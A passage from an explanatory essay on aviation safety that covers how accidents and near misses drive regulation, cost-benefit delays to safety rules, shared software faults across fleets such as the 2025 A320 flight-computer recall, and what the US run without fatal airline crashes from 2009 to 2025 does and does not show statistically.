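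| August 1986 | DC-9 and a light aircraft, Cerritos, California | 82 | A law requiring collision-avoidance equipment |

In 1956 the two airliners were flying where controllers had no radar and pilots had to watch for other aircraft themselves. Congress held hearings, but Business Jet Traveler says there was little resolve to act until the 1958 collisions. Radar then let controllers keep airliners apart, but it did not protect a crew if a controller or another pilot made a mistake.

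According to Washington Monthly (1979), pilots wanted a warning system in the cockpit and controllers wanted one on the ground, so neither existed a year after the San Diego collision. The FAA expected to have something ready by the mid-1980s. Congress set a deadline only after the Cerritos collision, and airlines eventually had until the end of 1993 to install a cockpit system. The system exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates how soon they could collide, and issues an instruction to climb or descend. It can do so only if the other aircraft transmits its altitude, which the light aircraft at Cerritos could not do. The FAA therefore also required more light aircraft near busy airports to carry transponders that report altitude.

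### Aloha flight 243 and the limits of testing

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, fell to her death, but the pilots landed the aircraft. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes this as an "epistemic accident", one that happens because a belief engineers had good reason to hold turns out to be false.

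The 737's designers divided its skin into ten-inch panels with straps between them. They expected a tear to open one panel like a flap and let the air out harmlessly, and they allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Boeing tested the design by driving 15-inch blades through a pressurised section. It also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number in the aircraft's intended life, without producing a major crack.

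That test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and made short flights in salty air. The glue between its metal sheets had failed, and salt water got in and corroded the metal, which strained the rivets. Tiny cracks formed along a row of rivets and suddenly joined into a crack too long for the straps to stop. Boeing had also tested an older fuselage, but its glue was sound and it had not been exposed to Hawaii's salty air.

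Downer argues that engineers use their existing theories to decide what a test can leave out. If a theory wrongly treats something as unimportant, tests based on it will probably miss the error. Testing every combination of age, climate and manufacturing fault would take decades and hundreds of aircraft, which would make the test much the same as airline service.

Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several trivial faults happen to combine. Perrow's main example is the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The same combination of faults is unlikely to happen again, so engineers learn little from it. An epistemic accident results from a false belief, such as one about metal fatigue, that affects every aircraft built on it. The accident will probably recur until somebody discovers the error, so engineers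 can learn a great deal from the first one. The two Comet crashes are good examples.

Aloha 243 is a weaker example than Downer needs. The industry already knew that the joints on early 737s could come apart and crack, and in 1987 the FAA had ordered airlines to inspect some of them. The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance. The surprise was how suddenly the small cracks joined up. Downer replies that the argument doesn't depend on Aloha, because engineers must sometimes act on reasonable beliefs that are false. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't show how many accidents result from such beliefs, and Downer accepts that many others are avoidable. Downer also counts the DC-10's door failures as epistemic. That cannot excuse the 1974 crash, because a door had blown open and damaged the floor in a ground test in 1970 and again in flight in 1972.

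### When an accident can teach anything

Learning from accidents depends on five conditions:

1. The loss has a limit.
2. Wreckage and flight recorders survive.
3. Investigators find a cause.
4. The remedy reaches the whole fleet.
5. The industry keeps operating.

Airline accidents almost always meet the condition about loss. The deadliest, a collision between two 747s on a runway at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, but airlines elsewhere could keep flying and apply the lessons. It would not be reasonable to rely on learning from accidents for a technology whose first serious failure could kill millions.

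Investigators usually recover enough evidence, though it sometimes takes great persistence. Air France flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, and searchers took nearly two years to find the wreckage. In *Timely Accident Reports Strengthen Aviation Safety*, Searle (2025), IATA's director of safety, credits the investigation with changes to aircraft parts, flight recorders and pilot training.

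Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, a Boeing 777 with 239 people on board, disappeared on 8 March 2014. The governments involved suspended a search of 120,000 square kilometres of seabed after it had cost $145 million (Fortune, 2017). Later searches also failed. *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370* (Schuler, 2026) reports that another began on 6 December 2026. A few pieces of debris have washed ashore, but nobody has found the main wreckage or the recorders.

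If a fault in the aircraft caused the loss, other 777s may still have it. No other 777 has vanished in the twelve years since, which limits how common such a fault can be, but engineers can't repair a fault they haven't identified. The disappearance did lead to better tracking standards. Since 2018, ICAO has called for airlines to track large airliners over the oceans at least every 15 minutes.

The condition about finding a cause fails more often. ICAO's members have agreed that investigators should publish their first findings within 30 days and, if possible, their full report within a year. Searle found that 43% of investigations into accidents from 2018 to 2023 had produced no final report, including 12 accidents that killed 242 people. Airlines may still have learned from those accidents, because investigators can issue urgent recommendations early and regulators can act on them at once.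 But other countries have less information to learn from if the full explanation is never published.

*The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026) suggests that accidents have become so rare that many countries have lost the capacity to investigate them. Africa has the highest accident rate but the lowest share of completed reports, 19%. UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities* gives 81% for the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Searle's explanation could still apply to Africa, because many of its countries have little air traffic and may each see few accidents even at a high rate. Lack of money and trained staff could also explain Africa's low share, and Searle suspects political interference in some cases.

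The DC-10 shows what happens when a remedy fails to reach every aircraft. The lessons of a crash can be used even if the company that suffered it fails, but the industry has to survive. The Comet lost most of its market to Boeing and Douglas, whose engineers could use what investigators had learned from it. The Hindenburg fire killed 36 people in 1937 and ended the passenger airship business, so no later airship passengers could benefit from its lessons.

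### Why known hazards wait

Each hazard in this table had given a clear warning before the later accident.

| Hazard | Earlier warning | Later accident | Deaths in the later accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 cargo door | Door lost over Ontario, 1972 | Paris, 1974 | 346 |
| Light aircraft near airports | San Diego collision, 1978 | Cerritos, 1986 | 82 |
| Fire in a cargo hold | Fire on an American Airlines flight, 1988 | ValuJet 592, 1996 | 110 |
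| Exploding fuel tank | Explosion on the ground at Manila, 1990 | TWA 800, 1996 | 230 |

Critics blame some of these delays on cost-benefit tests. The Air Current explains that US agencies must show that the benefits of a major new rule outweigh its costs, a requirement that Ronald Reagan made explicit in 1981. For a safety rule, most of the benefit is usually

expected deaths without the rule × share the rule would prevent × value of a statistical life

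The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The Department of Transportation used a value of $13.7 million in 2024, which is equivalent to a million people each paying $13.70 to reduce their chance of death by one in a million.

Analysts can apply the formula before anyone has died, but a crash makes their estimate of expected deaths much easier to defend. Suppose a remedy costs $400 million and would certainly prevent a crash that kills 100 people. Preventing the crash is worth $1.37 billion, so the rule passes if the chance of the crash without the remedy is above 29%. Before a crash like this has happened, analysts may have no good way to tell whether that chance is 5% or 50%.

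After the 1988 cargo fire, the NTSB asked the FAA to require fire detectors in cargo holds. The FAA refused because it thought the gain in safety would not justify the cost. The ValuJet crash slowly changed its position. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Year After ValuJet Crash, Public Pushes Airline Safety* reported that about 25 major airlines had promised to install the equipment voluntarily, but the FAA had still not written the rules. The agency issued them in 1998 and gave airlines until 2001 to comply.

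The test works especially badly for equipment that gathers evidence. In 2013 the FAA declined to require flight recorders in smaller turbine aircraft because it could not estimate how many lives the data would save. The recorders would have cost an estimated $20,000 each, or $180 million in total. At today's prices and the 2024 value of a statistical life, saving about 18 lives would cover that cost. The Air Current describes a Cessna Caravan that crashed near Moscow in 2005, killing eight people. Unlike most Caravans, it carried recorders, which showed that the published minimum speeds for flying in ice were too low. The same error had contributed to several earlier crashes, but investigators had not recognised it.

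TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York on 17 July 1996 when fuel vapour ignited in its centre tank. That December the NTSB recommended making the vapour less flammable, for example by filling the empty part of the tank with nitrogen. In 2001 an industry advisory group judged this too expensive, and the FAA ordered manufacturers to look for possible sources of sparks instead. FAA engineers then developed a simpler nitrogen system. The FAA proposed a rule on tank flammability in 2005 and issued it in 2008, and airlines had until at least the end of 2017 to finish modifying older aircraft.

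In its 2005 proposal, the FAA estimated that the rule would cost about $808 million over 49 years, including $313 million for existing aircraft. It estimated that one large airliner exploding in flight would cost society $1.2 billion. If we ignore when the money would be spent, the rule would pay for itself by preventing an average of two-thirds of an explosion over the 49 years. Centre fuel tanks exploded on three airliners between 1990 and 2001, at Manila, off New York and at Bangkok. With only three events, the 95% confidence range for the expected number in a period of that length is 0.6 to 8.8, so careful analysts could disagree widely about the rule's benefit.

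The case against the FAA also relies on a biased sample, because hazards that the agency corrects in time do not cause famous crashes. Boeing's reports alone lead to dozens of airworthiness directives in a typical year, and few of those can follow a fatal accident. The term "tombstone safety" therefore poorly describes how individual designs are routinely corrected. It fits better when a remedy would cost the whole industry a great deal.

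Michael Huerta, a former head of the FAA, told The Air Current that demanding absolute safety would leave no aviation industry. That justifies weighing costs, but it doesn't justify treating a benefit as zero because it is hard to measure. Congress can bypass the cost-benefit test, and has sometimes done so before anyone died. In 2024, it required airliners to keep 25 hours of cockpit audio after several close calls in which newer audio had overwritten the recording.

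### Looking for hazards first

Defenders of the current system point to safety management systems, formal routines for finding hazards before they cause harm. Before an airline introduces a new aircraft type or procedure, its staff list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each outcome is, and add precautions where the risk is too high. They then use incident reports and flight data to check whether the precautions work. The FAA has required scheduled US airlines to have such a system since 2018, and in 2024 it extended the requirement to charter operators and the main aircraft manufacturers.

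Congress passed a law ordering the rule for airlines after the 2009 Colgan crash, so even this requirement followed deaths. A formal system also doesn't guarantee that people will do the work well. Boeing already had a voluntary system when it delivered a 737 MAX 9 without the four bolts that should have held the door plug.

These systems address only part of the critics' complaint. The NTSB had identified the danger of cargo fires eight years before the ValuJet crash, so finding it didn't require a new method. An airline may decide to install fire detectors based on its own analysis, but a rule requiring its competitors to do the same must still pass the cost-benefit test unless Congress steps in.

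### Whether airlines remember

The cargo fires of 1988 and 1996 suggest that regulators learn more from deaths than from a lucky escape. The best evidence on airlines is a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, which found that airlines improved after accidents and obviously dangerous near misses, but not after subtler near misses. The study compared accidents with near misses, so it does not settle whether airlines learn more from fatal accidents than from minor ones.

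Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. Airlines may differ, since rockets fail far more often and a launch failure is hard to overlook.

The industry can gradually lose knowledge gained from accidents. An accident investigator writing in AIN (2016) on the anniversary of the ValuJet crash had worked on many accidents in which people had failed to learn from past mistakes, and thought the industry sometimes forgot even lessons it had written down. The MD-11's engine mount may be an example, since Boeing came to dismiss a danger that McDonnell Douglas had warned airlines about in 1980.

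## Allowing for software faults that every aircraft shares

Learning from failures works best when a flaw appears in one aircraft early enough to correct the others. A common-mode fault is a single flaw that can defeat several supposedly separate parts, or every aircraft of a type, at once, so it may not give this early warning. Hardware usually wears out at different speeds in different aircraft, but every copy of a program is identical, so a programming error is present in the whole fleet from the day airlines install the software.

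### Why the fleet's hours count for less

Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly nine hours a day. If a pump fails at random once in 10 million flight hours, one will fail somewhere in the fleet about every three years. Each failure affects a single aircraft, and the operators of the other 999 can treat it as a warning.

Now suppose the pumps are perfect, but the software has an error that appears when the clock reaches a certain date, three years after the fleet enters service. The aircraft fly almost 10 million hours without trouble before then, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one per 3.3 million hours. At that rate, the chance of a failure somewhere in the fleet on a given day would be about 1 in 365. When the date arrives, about 375 aircraft are in the air, and the software fails on all of them at once. If the fleet were ten times as large, the upper bound would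 be ten times lower, but the software would fail on about 3,750 aircraft.

The calculation goes wrong because it counts hours, while the software has run on only about 1,100 dates. As with Daniels and Tudor's program that mishandles 29 February, running more copies tests no new dates. Other conditions can repeat in the same way, so a million hours without a failure on ordinary routes may mostly repeat the same easy conditions.

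Isolated and shared faults can also have the same average failure rate. If a shared fault disabled all 375 airborne aircraft at once, every 1,140 years on average, it would cause as many failures per flight hour as the pump. Ten years of records would probably include about three pump failures, but there would be a 99% chance that they showed no sign of the shared fault.

### The A320 order of November 2025

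On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising in smooth air between Cancún and Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that copies the investigators' records, reports that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The drop probably happened as control switched between the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025) reports that JetBlue traced the fault to the second ELAC and replaced it.

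Replacing one aircraft's computer did not remove the suspected flaw from the thousands of others that used the same software. On 28 November, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) told airlines to replace software version L104 with the previous version, L103+, in both ELACs before the next flight. EASA and the FAA made this compulsory the same day. Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) put the number of affected aircraft at about 6,000, more than half the global fleet. The change took about three hours of labour per aircraft, and by 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed it, according to Airbus (2025).

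The suspected trigger was a single event upset, in which one high-energy particle changes a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, inside a computer. Particles strike computers one at a time, but every aircraft running the software shared its inability to cope with such an error. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, described the usual protections. Three channels may perform the same calculation, so that two correct answers outvote a corrupted one. The landing-gear software that Daniels helped write for the Airbus A380 kept three copies of critical data so that it could detect and restore a damaged copy. Daniels suspected, but was only guessing, that L104 had added a function without enough protection of this kind.

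EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It gives the worst case as an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength. When EASA announced the directive, it attributed the susceptibility to a software update. That update supported an Airbus programme to give older types more of the A350's protections against loss of control, so a change intended to improve safety apparently introduced a new danger.

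Airbus (2025) initially pointed to "intense solar radiation". Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, found this puzzling because radiation at the aircraft's altitude had been normal that day. In *Single Event Upset*, STCE, a Belgian space-weather centre, says a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. It also reports that Airbus reached its diagnosis by ruling out other explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. If normal background radiation can trigger the fault, avoiding solar storms would not have been enough to prevent it.

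A solar storm on 11 November, while airlines were still using L104, briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times normal. Visual Approach knew of no aircraft anomalies during the storm (*A320 groundings there was no solar flare*), but this is weak reassurance. If the chance of an upset is proportional to radiation, three hours at ten times normal provide only as much evidence as 30 ordinary hours. Ryden and Dyer say that a storm in 1956 was 100 times more intense. Three hours of that would give an exposed aircraft about as much radiation as four months of continuous flight in normal conditions.

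The service record could not have shown that the fault was acceptably rare. At nine hours a day, 6,000 aircraft fly about 20 million hours a year. Even if L104 had flown that long without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate of catastrophic failures would have been one per 6.7 million hours, about 150 times the limit of one per billion hours. Airbus and the regulators therefore had good reason to act on their analysis of one mild event without waiting for others.

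### A 787 left switched on for 248 days

The 787's timer fault would have given no warning. In 2015 the FAA announced that a 787 powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. Each of the four main units that control the engine-driven generators contained a software counter. When the counter passed its highest value, the unit would enter a protective mode and stop its generator supplying power. If all four units had been switched on at the same time, they would also shut down at the same time.

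The figure of 248 days fits a counter that adds one every hundredth of a second and runs out of room at 2³¹:

2³¹ ÷ (100 × 86,400) ≈ 248.6 days

Boeing had found the fault in laboratory testing. The FAA's order covered 28 US-registered aircraft and required airlines to switch the power off completely at least every 120 days until Boeing could supply new software. Aircraft elsewhere had the same fault. If 250 aircraft stay switched on all year except for a monthly restart, they accumulate about 2.2 million powered hours. Those hours are no evidence about how the software behaves on day 249, because no counter runs past its 31st day.

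### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 operating Qantas flight 72 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight computers with measurements such as speed and the angle at which the wing meets the air, had begun sending false data. The computers could filter out a brief spike in the angle by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but they could accept a second spike that came just as that period ended. On flight 72 they did, and lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening.

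STCE quotes the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's conclusion that the accident combined a failure in one unit with a "design limitation" in software used throughout the A330 and A340 fleets. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this limitation had led to a pitch-down. That many hours without a failure would have supported an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 9 million hours, which might have been accurate but would not have revealed the flaw. Airbus rewrote the software so that the same pattern of spikes could not cause another pitch-down.

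### Four engines and one cloud of ash

Shared causes also defeat hardware. The British Airways 747 that lost all four engines in volcanic ash in 1982 had three more engines than it needed to stay in the air for a time. If each engine independently had a 1-in-50,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all four would fail in that hour would be

(1/50,000)⁴ = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹

or about once in six billion billion hours. The answer is meaningless here, because every engine was taking in the same ash. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, notes that airlines had taught pilots to treat signs of a quadruple engine failure as a fault in the instruments.

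Downer gives two other examples. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and its fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps and fluid. In the other case, the same maintenance staff worked on all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 and left the oil seals out of each one. Duplicating parts protects an aircraft only from causes that don't affect all the duplicates.

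### Dissimilar computers and separately written programs

Two identical computers can protect against a broken component, but not against a mistake in the program they both run. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed this way in June 1996. Its guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle, and the computer shut down. The backup ran the same software and shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The code came from the earlier Ariane 4, whose flights had never produced so large a number.

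Aircraft manufacturers guard against shared software faults with dissimilar redundancy, in which the backup has a different design. The A320 has spoiler elevator computers that can move the elevators if both elevator aileron computers (ELACs) fail, and they use different processors and separately written programs. This backup helps when an ELAC stops or detects its own error, but it helps less when an ELAC sends a plausible but wrong command, because something must first detect the error.

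The equipment that chooses between computers can also fail. Downer quotes a warning in a 1993 report to the FAA that some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly", because they have no backup. The JetBlue upset probably occurred during a switch between computers. Engineers must also anticipate how equipment will fail. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched up after leaving Perth because a failed accelerometer produced a high voltage. The designers had expected a failed unit to produce none.

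Another precaution is to measure the same quantity in different ways, such as using air pressure, radar and satellite navigation to find altitude. But buffeting or moisture can affect several kinds of instrument at once, and designers with similar training may all regard the same conditions as too unusual to plan for.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

If separately written programs failed independently, engineers could multiply their failure probabilities and reach very low figures. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of this assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked separately but used the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million inputs.

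Butler and Finelli give the average failure rate as 0.0007 per input. There are 27 × 26 ÷ 2 = 351 possible pairs of programs. If failures were independent, the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed should have been no more than about

351 × 0.0007² × 1,000,000 ≈ 172

The actual number was 1,255, more than seven times as many. On some inputs, as many as eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, at 99% confidence. Programmers had sometimes made the same mistake, and sometimes made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

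Difficult inputs can have this effect even if the teams never communicate. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, each program independently has an even chance of failing on it, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000. Multiplying the rates for two programs gives one joint failure in 4 million inputs, but they actually fail together once in 4,000 because both fail only on the hard inputs.

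Supporters of using multiple program versions criticised the experiment, including Algirdas Avižienis, a computer scientist who had pioneered the approach. They argued that its method for developing the programs was not rigorous enough, and that better specifications and testing would have removed many shared errors. They also questioned whether a small program written by students could represent industrial software.

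Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether programs fail independently, and had never claimed that using several versions was useless. They also pointed out that their critics' own experiments had relied on students. Their reply is convincing on independence, since one clear counterexample shows that engineers cannot take it for granted. Butler and Finelli add that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result. The critics still have a point about how often versions fail together, because professional teams with better methods might have far fewer shared failures. Downer reads the evidence as showing that different designs are safer than identical copies, but less safe than they would be if their failures were independent.

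### Why experiments cannot establish independence

Better experiments could measure the shared failures of better programs, but only up to a point. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each result, so the system fails when at least two are wrong. If each program fails once in a million runs, independence gives a system failure probability of

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

per run. At one run per second, that is about one failure per 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

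To narrow that range, engineers would have to measure how often two programs fail together. This rate cannot be higher than the failure rate of the whole system, so if the system is reliable enough for an airliner, joint failures will be too rare to observe in any practical test. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs failed independently, there would be about one joint failure in 3 billion hours. If there were actually one in 10 million hours, the chance of seeing none in a 100-year test would still be about 92%. The testers might then conclude that the programs were independent when the system was about 300 times less reliable than they thought.

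Experiments on unreliable programs produce enough joint failures to study, but the results may not apply to reliable ones. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove that programs fail independently but can never confirm it at the reliability aircraft require. Engineers could still argue for independence based on how teams developed the programs. Butler and Finelli found such arguments too weak to justify treating independence as an axiom, because programming errors come from human reasoning and don't follow physical laws as hardware failures do.

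They also predicted that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent without major changes in how engineers designed and verified critical software. The long decline in fatal airline accidents does not support this prediction. But the decline doesn't refute their argument about experiments, because a system can be very reliable even if nobody could have proved it beforehand.

### Limiting the damage from an unknown fault

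One defence is to limit what software may command, which does not depend on finding the fault or on two programs failing independently. A separate device that stops the elevators from moving far enough to overstress the aircraft can contain a wrong command, whatever caused it. Boeing's revised MCAS, for instance, is limited so that the pilots keep enough control to overcome it. Such limits could also prevent the large control movements an aircraft may need to avoid a collision. If the limit is part of the shared software, it may fail along with the program it is meant to restrain.

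Introducing software in stages exposes fewer people to a new fault, but a small trial is unlikely to reveal a rare one. If airlines had tried L104 on 60 aircraft for a year before installing it more widely, those aircraft would have flown about 200,000 hours. If the fault causes an upset once in 20 million hours, the trial would have had only a 1% chance of revealing it. Staging is still useful because some of the fleet keeps flying with software that has a longer record. Keeping the old version available also helps. In November 2025, it allowed most airlines to correct their A320s within days.

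Staging gives no protection against an error tied to a calendar date if every aircraft has the new software by that date. All their clocks reach the date at the same time, even if the aircraft received the software in different months.

Pilots are a backup of a very different design. They can improvise when computers do something nobody expected, and the Qantas crew regained control and landed safely. But Downer points out that monitoring a reliable system is boring and gives people little practice at dealing with its failures. Pilots can also add a second failure to the first. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland 737 responded to a failing engine by shutting down the healthy one, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England.

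Even very capable crews offer limited protection when a fault strikes many aircraft at the same time. If such a fault disabled the flight controls of 375 aircraft and 99% of crews recovered, about four aircraft would still crash. Investigators could not learn from the first crash before the others happened.

### Which shared faults a clean record rules out

A large fleet is likely to reveal faults with common triggers. The table assumes that the trigger occurs at random and at a constant average rate, and that somebody notices the resulting failure. The 20 million hours are about a year's flying by 6,000 aircraft.

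| Average flight hours between triggers | Chance that 20 million hours reveal the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Almost 100% |
| 10 million | 86% |
| 100 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 2% |

A clean year therefore makes it very unlikely that there is a trigger that occurs every million hours, but is almost no evidence against one that occurs every billion hours. More flying would help rule out such rare triggers, provided the flights covered the conditions in which they arise.

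Flying more hours does not reveal a fault whose trigger the fleet has never encountered, such as a future date, a stronger solar storm or a new kind of interference with navigation signals. Engineers have to look for these faults by examining the design and testing unusual conditions. Airlines could have flown the 787 for decades without discovering its timer fault, as long as they happened to switch the power off at least once every 248 days.

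## Judging the sixteen years without a fatal US airline crash

Airliners can also use dangerous airspace for decades without colliding, and US airlines were using such airspace between 2009 and 2025. On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. On 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 collided with an army helicopter near Washington. People often described the period between these accidents as sixteen years without a fatal US airline crash.

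### What the claim counts

The period was two weeks short of sixteen years, and the claim counts only some airlines and some deaths. It concerns scheduled passenger flights under Part 121 of the US regulations. Part 121 covers passenger aeroplanes with more than nine seats and the larger cargo aircraft, according to the NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* (2026). The claim leaves out the cargo flights. Flight Safety Foundation noted that 2014 was the fifth year in a row in which no passenger died, but two cargo crashes had killed nine people in 2013. The claim also excludes foreign airlines, and therefore the three passengers who died when an Asiana Airlines 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013.

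Two passengers on US airlines also died in accidents. In April 2018 a fan blade broke in an engine of Southwest flight 1380, and debris smashed a window and killed the woman beside it. In October 2019 PenAir flight 3296 ran off the end of a runway at Unalaska, Alaska, and a piece of propeller came through the cabin wall and killed a man. The NTSB's *Aviation* summary for 2018 lists one fatal accident among the year's 31 Part 121 accidents. The claim of sixteen years without a fatal crash also leaves out deaths outside the aircraft. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* records one in 2022 that involved a commercial airline.

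More accurately, for almost sixteen years no accident on a scheduled US passenger airline killed more than one person on board.

### How low a risk the run can show

The bound depends on the number of flights. The NTSB's *Aviation Statistical Reports* give 9.5 million scheduled departures in each of 2009 and 2010 and a preliminary 8.9 million in 2011. Flight Safety Foundation gives 8.9 million for 2014. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics counted 9.0 million US flights in the year to September 2019 and 6.6 million in the following year, when the pandemic began. Filling the gaps between these figures gives about 135 million departures from the Colgan crash to the PSA crash. An error of five million either way would change the bound by only 4%.

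| Accidents counted | Number before the 2025 collision | 95% upper bound | Number to the end of 2025 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than one person on board died | 0 | 1 in 45 million flights | 1 | 1 in 30 million flights |
| Anyone on board died | 2 | 1 in 21 million flights | 3 | 1 in 18 million flights |

The collision changed these bounds only moderately, but it raised the observed death rate about thirtyfold. By IATA's measure of fatality risk, the two single deaths add up to about 0.03 of an aircraft, which over 135 million flights gives a risk of one in 4.4 billion. With the collision included, the risk to the end of 2025 was one in 140 million. Using the first figure as the risk of flying therefore meant relying on the absence of a single event.

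The next table compares the run with earlier years. It includes only crashes that killed more than one person on board and leaves out deliberate acts such as the hijackings of 2001. Departure counts for the years before 2009 come from the NTSB.

| Period | Departures (millions) | Crashes | Departures per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 59 | 8 | 7 million |
| 1999–2008 | 106 | 7 | 15 million |
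| 2009–2025 | About 144 | 2 | About 72 million |

If the risk had stayed at its 1999–2008 level, airlines would have had about nine such crashes on average in the run's 135 million flights. The chance of none would have been e^(−8.9), or about one in 7,000.

That figure depends on knowing the old rate exactly, but the rate is estimated from only seven crashes. A fairer test, as with IATA's world figures, is to assume that a crash was equally likely on any flight in either period. The earlier decade had 44% of the flights, so the chance that all seven crashes fell within it is 0.44⁷, or about one in 300.

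Even this makes the run look stronger than it is, because people chose its start and end to fall between two crashes. Comparing whole calendar years includes both crashes, giving seven fatal crashes from 1999 to 2008 and two from 2009 to 2025. Luck alone would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in 28. If the earlier period starts in 1992 instead, the chance falls to about one in 350. US airline flying almost certainly became safer, but the run is weaker evidence of this than it looks, and much of the evidence comes from the two decades before it.

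### Whether the rules after Colgan explain it

As Colgan 3407 slowed on its approach, a device shook the control column to warn that the wings were about to stall. The captain pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Investigators thought both pilots were probably tired.

Congress responded in 2010 with a law on pilots' experience, training and rest. Since 2013 a first officer has needed an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flying. Before that, 250 hours was enough. Former military pilots and graduates of approved aviation courses can qualify with fewer hours. Since January 2014, passenger airlines have also had to give pilots at least ten hours off before a duty period, though cargo airlines are exempt.

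The pilots' union and the families of the Colgan victims defend the 1,500-hour rule by pointing to the safety record since. Regional airlines, which hire most new pilots, argue that the rule worsens a pilot shortage and that flying solo in a light aircraft teaches little about flying an airliner with a colleague. They add that both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours when they crashed. Defenders answer that the captain had only about 600 hours when Colgan hired him, so the rule would have made him wait longer to fly for an airline.

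Neither side can settle the matter with the accident record, because the rule applied to every US airline at once and left no comparison group. Other evidence is mixed. University researchers studied regional airlines' training records and found that a new pilot's type of schooling mattered more than a high number of hours. European airlines can hire first officers with about 200 hours, and fatal crashes are rare there too. In 2019 an Atlas Air cargo jet crashed in Texas after a first officer with about 5,000 hours reacted wrongly to an accidental change in the autopilot's mode. This evidence suggests that 1,500 hours is a poor measure of experience, though it doesn't show that experience is useless.

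The timing also limits how much of the run the rules can explain. Airlines made about 41 million of the run's 135 million flights before the experience rule took effect. At the old crash rate, those flights would be expected to have 2.7 crashes, with about a 7% chance of none.

The causes of the earlier crashes are more informative. Of the seven between 1999 and 2008, three resulted largely from poor maintenance: Alaska Airlines flight 261, an Air Midwest flight that crashed at Charlotte in 2003 after a mechanic set its elevator cables wrongly, and a Chalk's Ocean Airways seaplane that lost a wing off Miami in 2005. More experienced or better-rested pilots probably would not have prevented these crashes. If maintenance had not improved, we would expect about four more such crashes in the sixteen years, with about a 2% chance of none. So unless US airlines were very lucky, something besides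 the Colgan rules must have made flying safer.

### Equipment, shared data and luck

Improved equipment and the industry's joint safety programmes fit the timing better. Crashes per flight had halved between the first two periods in the table, while airlines were installing terrain warning systems and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team was choosing its first projects. No one on board a scheduled US airliner died in an accident in 2007 or 2008.

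The overall accident rate hardly fell. It was 3.2 per million scheduled departures in 1999–2008, according to the NTSB, and 3.0 in 2014, according to Flight Safety Foundation. Many accidents have little to do with the dangers that destroy aircraft. In Flight Safety Foundation's worldwide figures, turbulence was the most common category in 2025 for the fourth year running, with 26 of the 101 airliner accidents. The team's focus on the deadliest kinds of accident could explain why deadly crashes fell steeply while the total rate held steady, but so could luck in how the worst events turned out.

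Luck probably contributed. If the true rate was one crash per 72 million flights, the observed rate for 2009–2025, then 135 million flights would produce about two crashes on average and none about 15% of the time. On that view, the system had become much safer, and luck also helped. AeroSafety World (2010) described 2009, the year of the Colgan crash, as a relatively good year for US accident rates, an early example of why not to read much into such figures.

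### The runway near misses of 2023

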